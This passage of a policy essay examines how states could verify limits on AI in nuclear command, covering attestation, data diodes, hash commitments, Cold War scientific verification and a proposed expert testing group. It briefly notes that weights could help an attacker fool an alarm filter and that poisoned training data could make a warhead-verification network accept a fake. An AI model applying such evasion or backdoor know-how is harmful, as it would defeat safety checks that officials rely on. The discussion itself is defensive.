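A government could show that it has tested a system by inviting foreign officers to watch a drill and count how many false assessments the crew accepted. European states already invite foreign observers to large conventional exercises. But a crew that performs well in front of observers may perform worse at night or with different software. The drill could also reveal how long the crew takes to decide, so the host would probably use an imaginary command post, which would weaken the evidence.

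A report from an outside laboratory would reveal less. The laboratory's staff would work inside the command's secure building and follow a published test procedure. They would leave all the data behind and publish only the result, the pass mark and a digital fingerprint of the program. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists what states might share for such inspections: the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its code, its training data and its logs, with protections for secrets. An attacker could use the weights of an alarm filter to find ways to fool it, so only the laboratory should see them.

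It would be hard to find a laboratory that could both get access to the system and convince Beijing. An American weapons laboratory could get access but would not convince Beijing. A Swiss one might, but it would not be given access. Even within the United States, the government may need new ways for developers and evaluators to work together on classified or isolated systems, according to the 2026 report of the Federation of American Scientists.

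### Showing which version is installed

A government can commit itself to one version of a program without revealing it. The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the digital fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same fingerprint. The government combines its program *m* with a long random number *r* and publishes

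*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*),

where *H* is the hash function. The random number prevents a rival from testing guesses about the program. After an accident, the government could give *r* and *m* to an investigator, who would calculate *c* again and compare it with the published value.

Software companies use fingerprints to show that nobody has altered a download. In nuclear command, a commitment would prove that the government had chosen a version by a certain date, but not that the program was safe or that any computer was running it. The investigator would have to see the program to check it.

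Newer cryptography can avoid that disclosure. Lawfare describes techniques that let one side run agreed code on its private data and let the other side verify the result without seeing the data. A government could use them to prove that the program behind *c* had passed an agreed test while keeping the program secret. These proofs take far more computing than the test itself, so they would suit a small alarm filter better than a large language model.

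Engineers can show that a computer is running the approved program through attestation, which uses a chip with a secret signing key. When the computer starts, the chip records the fingerprint of each piece of software that loads. An inspector sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprints. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer. If the signature is valid and the fingerprints match those of the approved software, the inspector has good evidence that the computer started with that software.

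Cloud companies sell attestation to customers who want to know what is running on a rented machine. It works less well between rival states, because the state being inspected owns the computer and can spend years trying to extract the key from its chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken commercial chips of this kind in the laboratory. Neither state would trust a chip that the other had made, and the inspected state would worry that a foreign chip in its command centre might transmit information.

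As an alternative, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests monitoring ordinary chips with external devices, some of which engineers could retrofit to existing hardware. Rivals might design such a device together, but this could require the trust that the device is meant to replace. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, cites a study by Jeffrey Ding of past cooperation on nuclear safety. Ding found that states needed a high degree of trust to share more complex technology, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

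Attestation from one computer also cannot be used to check the computer next to it. Many proposals for AI treaties deal with this by watching large data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concludes that, with substantial preparation, verifying limits on AI development that requires thousands of specialised chips need be no harder than problems that nuclear arms control has already managed. Baker is more optimistic than Lin, but Lin is writing about code inside nuclear command. An undeclared alarm filter might need only a few ordinary chips, so inspectors looking for large data centres would miss it.

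For AI in general, AMC Insights (2026) recommends continuous monitoring, followed by on-site inspection when something looks unusual. A nuclear command would find it hard to accept continuous monitoring, because a rival could infer from a change in activity that a crisis alert had begun. Occasional visits would reveal less but would give a cheating state time to prepare.

### Keeping AI away from the launch equipment

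A promise that no AI path leads to launch could mean that no AI program is electronically connected to the launch equipment or, more broadly, that no AI output influences the decision to launch. The United States could not honestly make the broader promise, since Strategic Command already uses AI to interpret data. Only the narrower promise is suited to inspection, because inspectors could not check how AI influences a decision through conversations and briefings.

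To keep AI separate from the launch equipment, engineers would put that equipment on its own network, with no cable or radio link from any computer that runs AI. If the network had to report the condition of the missiles, it could use a data diode, an optical link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so that no signal can return. A separate radio would print incoming orders. Two people would check each order against sealed codes and then operate the launch controls by hand. Power plants and intelligence agencies already use data diodes, and American crews already check orders this way.

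Pravda.Ru, a weak source, mentions proposals for intelligence to reach command centres only through one-way links (data diodes) with human operators, backed by analogue fuses and two-key authentication. A diode that points into a command centre stops data from leaking out but still lets false warnings in. To protect the launch equipment from outside software, the diode has to point away from it.

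Inspectors could check this arrangement without reading any code. They would trace the cables, look for antennas and confirm that the diode has no transmitter at the receiving end. They could pick a launch centre at random from a list, so that a state that cheated would have to disguise every centre. Of the four claims, this one is closest to traditional arms control. But the owner could lay a new cable after the visit, and few governments would let a rival into a working launch centre. A state could show visitors a training centre instead, but that would prove only that the design exists.

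The Arms Control Association suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automating its proposed firebreaks. If a firebreak is itself a program, inspectors again have to establish which version is installed, which is harder than checking that a connecting cable is absent.

### Do pledges help if nobody can check them?

Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Quantify* that "an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance." The historical record only partly supports this. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw many of their country's tactical nuclear weapons. Both countries withdrew thousands without agreeing to inspections, although Washington later accused Russia of not completing its withdrawals. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded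 its biological weapons programme after signing it.

A pledge can have an effect inside the government that makes it. If officials write it into contracts, suppliers have to leave out the forbidden connections. To break it, a government would have to hide the work from its own people or rely on their silence, as the Soviet Union did until defectors exposed its biological programme. In a 2024 War on the Rocks article, Scharre and Depp urged the United States to seek agreements with other nuclear powers on AI in nuclear systems. They now call China's 2024 pledge on human control a valuable first step. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that Washington had worked for a couple of years to get that statement. He would not call it an agreement, but he thinks it shows that the two countries have the same intent.

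Saltini and Pan, who are more sceptical, warned in War on the Rocks that there would be "no simple way to verify these commitments" even if all nuclear-armed states made them. Without benchmarks, they argue, such commitments offer "little more than an illusion of safety". A government that believes a rival's promise may neglect its own precautions, and the public may think the problem has been solved. Lin advises states to restrain their own use of AI instead of relying on mutual agreements. One of his tests is whether people could still run the system competently if the AI failed.

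The value of an unverified pledge depends on what a state could gain by cheating. A state that secretly let a program launch its missiles would run a great risk of an accident for little military advantage, so it has good reason to keep a promise not to. But the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so self-interest does not guarantee openness. A state that secretly used AI to find submarines while its rival held back could gain a decisive advantage. Lin's argument is strongest in this second case, and no government should give up such a capability for a promise it cannot check.

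### AI as a tool for inspectors

AI may be useful for verifying limits on nuclear weapons, even if AI itself is hard to verify. The Federation of American Scientists lists sorting satellite images and supporting verification among the lower-risk uses. American intelligence agencies already rely on machine learning for much of their initial image processing, because there are too many images for people to examine. An analyst checking compliance with a treaty usually has days to re-examine a doubtful image, so a false alarm does much less harm than it would in a warning centre.

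The United States also uses AI to look for illicit nuclear activity around the world by analysing large amounts of data from many kinds of sources, according to Su and colleagues. They do not say how often the AI misses such activity or raises a false alarm. An inspector would need both figures, measured in tests against deliberate concealment, because a cheat can choose the conditions under which the AI has to detect it.

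Researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy want to use AI to confirm that warheads are real. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) criticise existing zero-knowledge methods for needing a reference warhead. Comparing other objects with the reference can leak information about its design, and works only for warheads of the same type. They trained a neural network on simulated measurements to recognise a real warhead without a reference. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the project had completed only the first of three steps, and that the team could not disclose specific warhead data because the designs are classified.

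Without those data, an outside inspector cannot tell how often the network would accept a fake. The owner could also have poisoned the training data so that the network accepts one particular fake. To rule this out, the inspector would have to examine the training data, which may contain the secrets the method is meant to protect.

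## What can scientists and AI researchers contribute?

During the Cold War, diplomats often depended on physicists and seismologists to tell them whether a rival could cheat on a treaty undetected. Some of those scientists began talking to their counterparts on the other side well before their governments were ready to negotiate. AI researchers could do similar work on nuclear command, although governments have sometimes ignored good evidence.

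### Pugwash and the treaty on missile defence

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto that asked scientists to meet and assess the dangers of nuclear weapons. The first meeting took place two years later in the Canadian village of Pugwash. The Pugwash Conferences brought together senior American and Soviet scientists who had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy with each other.

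Scientists' best-studied contribution is to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles. American scientists had concluded that such defences would make both sides less safe. The cheapest response to a missile shield is to build more missiles, so shields would speed up the arms race. They would also give each side a reason to strike first in a crisis, because a shield could more easily stop retaliation from an enemy that had already lost many of its weapons. The physicist Frank von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, recounts that the Americans put this argument to Soviet colleagues in 1964 and proposed a treaty. Two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, later helped to persuade their government.

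Rani checks each step of this story in a case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, based largely on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista. There is strong evidence that the Americans changed Soviet scientists' minds. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after some smaller meetings. There is much less evidence of what the scientists then told Soviet leaders. The leaders may have wanted an arms control success and thought missile defence would not work anyway. Rani considers this about as likely as the scientists' argument having been crucial.

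In a 1972 document quoted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, Millionshchikov credited the Pugwash movement's proposals with six agreements, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But he was a leading member of the movement and was summing up its achievements for the Soviet Academy of Sciences.

Rani concludes that the scientists needed access to leaders, trust built over many meetings, and a moment when the leaders were already interested. In the United States, public pressure also helped. Von Hippel (2025) writes in *The Role of Scientists in Reducing Nuclear Threats* that Congress began to listen to scientific critics only after residents objected to the Army's plan to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of big cities. Andrei Sakharov, who had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had access to Nikita Khrushchev, but Khrushchev ignored his pleas for fewer high-yield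 tests.

American and Chinese AI researchers know each other far better than American and Soviet physicists did in 1957, so simply bringing them together would achieve less than it did then. It is harder to find people who understand both machine learning and missile warning, and whose leaders will listen to them.

### Seismologists who worked ahead of the diplomats

To enforce a ban on underground nuclear tests, states must be able to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested monitoring with sealed "black boxes" of seismic instruments (British Pugwash, 2025). But the governments could not agree on inspections, and their 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

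Ten years later, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional expert meetings would never produce a monitoring system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts. The group was to specify a worldwide network of seismic stations, the links between them and the centres that would process their data, but it had no authority to negotiate a treaty. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) lists American, Soviet, British, Indian and Pakistani participants in its first sessions, and a Chinese expert had joined by 1986.

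The group divided the data into two levels. Each station would routinely report a few numbers about every signal, such as its arrival time and strength, and send the full recording only on request. The first global test took place in 1984, eight years after the group began. In the second, in 1991, experimental centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, also processed full recordings. The third began in January 1995 and developed a prototype for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature the following year.

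VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) points out that the group started when there was little or no political support for a ban. Its research did not depend on progress in negotiations, so it could continue when they stalled. But the group's formal link to the Geneva conference gave governments a reason to pay for stations and tests.

The seismologists had a great advantage because they tested their system mainly on natural earthquakes, which happen every day and are not secret. AI researchers would have to find or invent equally harmless test cases.

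### Experiments on each other's territory

In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Ronald Reagan declined, and his officials argued that existing methods could not verify limits on testing well enough. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, wanted to show that these methods were good enough. On 28 May 1986 the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan six weeks later.

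The scientists brought instruments that could record higher frequencies than earthquake studies normally use. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) shows why, using Norwegian recordings from 1979. A distant earthquake hid the signal of a half-kiloton test in Kazakhstan at low frequencies, but the test appeared as a tall, narrow peak at higher frequencies.

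The project was partly political. Its purpose, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), was to demonstrate that verification was not an obstacle to a test ban. The Soviet government had not yet decided whether to let the Americans record any future Soviet nuclear tests, but Thomas Cochran, who led the project for the NRDC, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the project's success did not depend on that. In August the House of Representatives voted to suspend tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did so too. It took another six years to win enough support in the Senate to stop American testing.

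In a Russian account of the project, Amramina and Pilipenko say that it helped restart stalled talks and showed that scientists can achieve what politicians cannot. They are right about its influence, but the seismologists needed permission from both governments to set up their equipment.

Cochran and Velikhov organised another demonstration in 1989. American negotiators had said that nobody could distinguish nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspections. On 5 July a Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector flew near the cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea and detected a nuclear warhead from up to 70 metres away. The experiment showed that detection was possible, but not how well the detector would work against a state trying to hide a warhead, since the Soviet navy was cooperating.

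Von Hippel and his two co-authors, who all took part in this work, found that demonstrations and visits attracted far more attention from the public and governments than papers did. Workshops also produced results. At one in 1991, the American physicist Thomas Neff suggested to a Soviet official that the Soviet Union dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Under the resulting agreement, uranium from about 20,000 warheads supplied roughly half the fuel for American reactors for two decades.

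### When a government ignored the measurements

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The United States estimated the size of Soviet explosions from their seismic waves, using a formula based on tests in Nevada and the Sahara. Hot rock under Nevada weakens these waves, but the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so the formula made Soviet tests look too large. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that American scientists had known about the problem since the mid-1960s. An 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 would have measured 300 kilotons by the same formula.

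In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one about half as large as the data suggested. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The Reagan administration also insisted on another method, which measures the shock wave with a cable in a hole beside the bomb. A study for Congress concluded in 1988 that well-calibrated seismic measurements would be about as accurate as this method. Officials called the study flawed, but provided no technical evidence when a House committee asked for it.

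That year the two governments held an official Joint Verification Experiment, in which each side's scientists measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The administration's preferred method put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while Soviet seismologists measured 140.

Christopher Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and had helped with its campaign for a test ban, so he was not neutral. But the administration failed to supply evidence to the committee, which supports his and Gregory van der Vink's main argument that the administration opposed a test ban for other reasons and used verification as an excuse. More accurate instruments would not have changed its position. A military that wants a particular AI program could similarly dismiss a bad result by calling the test unrealistic. Researchers should therefore get officials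 to agree before a test on what result would count as a failure.

### What researchers could measure now

The Federation of American Scientists found at its roundtable in February 2026 that policymakers often do not know enough about AI models to write precise rules for them, and that developers often do not understand nuclear operations well enough to predict how their models would behave there. Participants called the models "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, and recommended testing the people and the software together.

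Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop wanted more psychological research on how the framing, order and style of information affect people's responses. Much of this research needs no classified data. For example, researchers could show the same fictional alarm to different people as raw sensor readings, a score of 99% or a fluent paragraph, and compare how many accept it in each format.

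Studies comparing how often people accept false alarms with different displays need to be fairly large. If people accept 8% of false alarms with one display and 4% with another, researchers need about 550 judgements of false alarms for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person judges 20, the answers are not fully independent, because some people are more trusting than others. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's answers, the number rises to about 1,600 judgements for each display, or 80 people.

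The participants also need test problems to judge. Researchers could build a public set that combines invented radars, satellites and missiles with real events that cause no political trouble, such as civilian rocket launches and bright meteors. These events could serve the same purpose as earthquakes did for the seismologists. The United States already publishes some data on meteors that government satellites detect. The researchers would have to keep some of the problems secret from developers.

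Laboratories in several countries could then pool their results to estimate failure rates. The 3,000 failure-free trials needed to support a limit of one in 1,000 would come to only 600 for each of five laboratories. Van der Vink and Paine show how combining independent measurements also reduces random error. If one seismic method is accurate to within a factor of 2, the uncertainty factor for *Z* independent methods is

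*F* = 2^(1/√*Z*),

which gives about 1.6 for two methods and 1.5 for three.

But pooling would not have corrected the error from Nevada, because the error affected every estimate in the same direction. A shared simulator would carry the same risk, so each laboratory should build its own, even though this costs more and makes the results harder to compare.

Researchers could also help diplomats by looking for loopholes in a draft agreement before states sign it. For example, if a draft said "AI shall not recommend nuclear use", they would try to design a system that complies with the wording but still makes a leader more likely to launch. If they could do this quickly, the wording would need revision.

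### Should AI researchers lead?

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of a US national laboratory argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control. Fujimoto and Benz think that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before but is not prepared for the new problems of military AI. They propose research on whether limits on computing power could make military AI less dangerous, how AI systems could help adversaries cooperate, and how to detect a gradual loss of human influence.

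Research on human influence looks like the most useful kind for nuclear warning programs, which may need only a few chips. A command could record how often its officers overrule the software each year. If the number fell, the software might have improved, or the officers might have stopped checking it. The command could find out which by planting errors to see whether the officers catch them.

Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that arms control can expose a country's weaknesses, and that some scholars think it can even make war more likely. They also note that decades of negotiation have not added verification to the Biological Weapons Convention. They argue that such obstacles make the risks more urgent. That is a good reason to do the research, but it does not make governments more likely to accept limits. Expecting AI researchers to "lead" may also be too much, since few of them know how a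 warning centre works, and they would do better as equal partners of people who do.

Other scientists have made more general appeals. In July 2025, eighty years after the first nuclear test, Nobel laureates and nuclear specialists met at the University of Chicago and issued a declaration on preventing nuclear war. Its recommendations included stronger human control and oversight of nuclear command. Famous signatories can attract public attention, which von Hippel considers important, but others would have to work out the technical details.

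Unofficial talks between rival countries are also under way. Pugwash met in Hiroshima in November 2025. Chinese and Western AI scientists have held dialogues since 2023, and in Beijing in 2024 they proposed red lines for AI, including one against helping people build weapons of mass destruction. The dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University deals more directly with nuclear command. So far, these talks have produced recommendations rather than joint experiments.

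### Two UN panels that cannot do this work

The UN has recently created scientific panels on nuclear war and on AI, but neither has a mandate to examine NC3. The nuclear panel, which the General Assembly set up in December 2024 over the opposition of Russia, France and Britain, has 21 members and is due to report in 2027. It studies the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, including its effects on climate, health and agriculture. Its mandate does not cover the causes of false alarms that could start such a war.

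The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, created in August 2025, has 40 members and assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI every year. Its mandate covers only non-military uses. It could still review civilian research on automation bias or software testing, and a nuclear command could use the results.

### An expert group that could start small

Someone would therefore have to create a new group. Participants in VERTIC's 2017 consultations on disarmament verification thought such a body should get its mandate from the UN General Assembly, so that states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have an equal say. A General Assembly mandate would also be the best long-term arrangement for AI. But six nuclear-armed states voted against resolution 80/23, and a group that waited for their support might never start. National academies of science could organise a first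 experiment themselves, with government observers, and ask for a UN mandate once they had results.

About twenty members would be enough. They could come from the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Britain or France, with several from non-nuclear states such as Sweden, Japan and Brazil. The group would need statisticians, psychologists, sensor engineers, people who test AI models and a few retired warning officers. Diplomats and lawyers could join occasionally, as participants in VERTIC's consultations suggested.

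For the first experiment, the group could simulate the warning centre of an invented country. Each volunteer would judge 20 false alarms mixed with some real attacks. A third of the volunteers would see separate sensor reports, a third would see a single picture merged by AI, and a third would see both side by side. With 80 people for each display, the experiment would need 240 volunteers, or 40 in each of six countries. That is enough to compare the displays but too few to compare the countries reliably, which might make governments more willing to take part.

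| | Group of Scientific Experts | Group on AI in nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Disarmament conference in Geneva | National academies at first, later the UN |
| Test material | Mainly natural earthquakes | An invented warning centre, meteors and civilian launches |
| Shared routinely | A few numbers about each signal | Test design, software version, errors and response times |
| Shared on request | Full seismic recordings | Full records of the fictional trials, without names |
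| Kept secret | – | Real sensor data, alarm settings and decision procedures |
| Output | Design and trials of a monitoring network | Public results, agreed definitions and a test kit |

The test kit would be the most useful output, because any nuclear command could run it in secret on its own displays. However, an enemy might learn from the published results which kinds of display mislead people. Using an invented warning centre limits that danger, but it also makes it less certain that the results apply to a real one.

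The seismologists waited eight years for their first global test. This group could probably hold its first test within two years because volunteers can take part over the internet, but governments might take much longer to act on the results.

### Secrecy, export rules and loyalty

Secrecy would hamper an expert group much as it hampers standards committees. If a retired officer tells the group that its invented warning centre is wrong, even that reveals something about the real one. Governments can also keep information secret after any reason for doing so has gone. Van der Vink and Paine report that the American government refused to release data on the size of several Soviet tests even after the Soviet Union had given permission. According to research on the early nuclear age cited by Hatz, secrecy can badly damage a government's own deliberations as well as the trust that cooperation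 requires.

Export rules can stop even a project that both governments support. In 1979 the United States proposed an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk. The Soviet Union accepted a few months later, but the United States had since tightened its technology controls in response to the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan and would not supply the equipment. An AI group could avoid some of these restrictions by using only published models and ordinary computers. Its organisers would still need legal advice, since helping to test military software can also fall under export rules.

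Scientists have national loyalties too. At technical talks in 1959, American and Soviet experts interpreted the same seismic data in ways that favoured their own governments. The Soviet government also closely watched its Pugwash delegation, which included a KGB agent. Rani suggests that this surveillance may have helped, because reports on the meetings could carry the American arguments to Soviet leaders. Chinese, Russian and American participants today should assume that their governments will learn what they say. If participants agree on the rules of an experiment in advance, their loyalties can affect its results less than they could affect a debate.

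Funding creates a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute paid for both of the Federation of American Scientists' meetings. Other researchers depend on defence ministries or on laboratories that design nuclear weapons. These ties don't prove that their conclusions are wrong, but a group with a single funder would be easy to dismiss. VERTIC's participants suggested UN funding, possibly with a voluntary trust fund. The group could also require members to declare their defence and company contracts.

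### AI companies as testers and suppliers

AI companies know more than most governments about how their models fail, and they sell those models to armed forces. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. AI companies can quickly change their voluntary limits on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its rules in January 2024, and Google dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later.

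A dispute in February 2026 showed how hard such limits are to defend. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes, but the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI made its own agreement for classified work, which it said ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

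These limits would probably exclude a model that launches nuclear weapons by itself, but would not clearly exclude one that summarises a missile warning or drafts options for a president. Anthropic said during the dispute that its proposed terms would have allowed its models to support missile defence, which relies on much of the same sensor data as nuclear warning. Companies' published rules for ordinary customers mention nuclear weapons mainly to stop people from building them.

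Participants in the 2026 roundtable wanted companies to draw red lines against the use of AI in launch authority, which companies could easily promise. A rule against using AI to advise on nuclear use during a crisis would restrict more, but a supplier may be unable to tell whether a military customer is following it, as Anthropic's uncertainty about its model's role at Minab suggests.

Companies can contribute more reliably as testers. Anthropic has worked with the US agency that maintains the country's warheads on a program that detects dangerous questions about nuclear weapons in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot. The agency supplied expertise on nuclear risks that the company lacked, and Anthropic reported 96% accuracy in early tests. The same division of labour could work for nuclear command, which this program does not involve.

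Companies could give the expert group fixed versions of their models, test records and access to staff who know how the models usually fail. They should not choose the test problems or decide whether their own product has passed. They could also promise not to punish employees who report that a customer is using a model for nuclear warning without adequate tests. An engineer with the right clearance might be the only person in the company who knows about such use.
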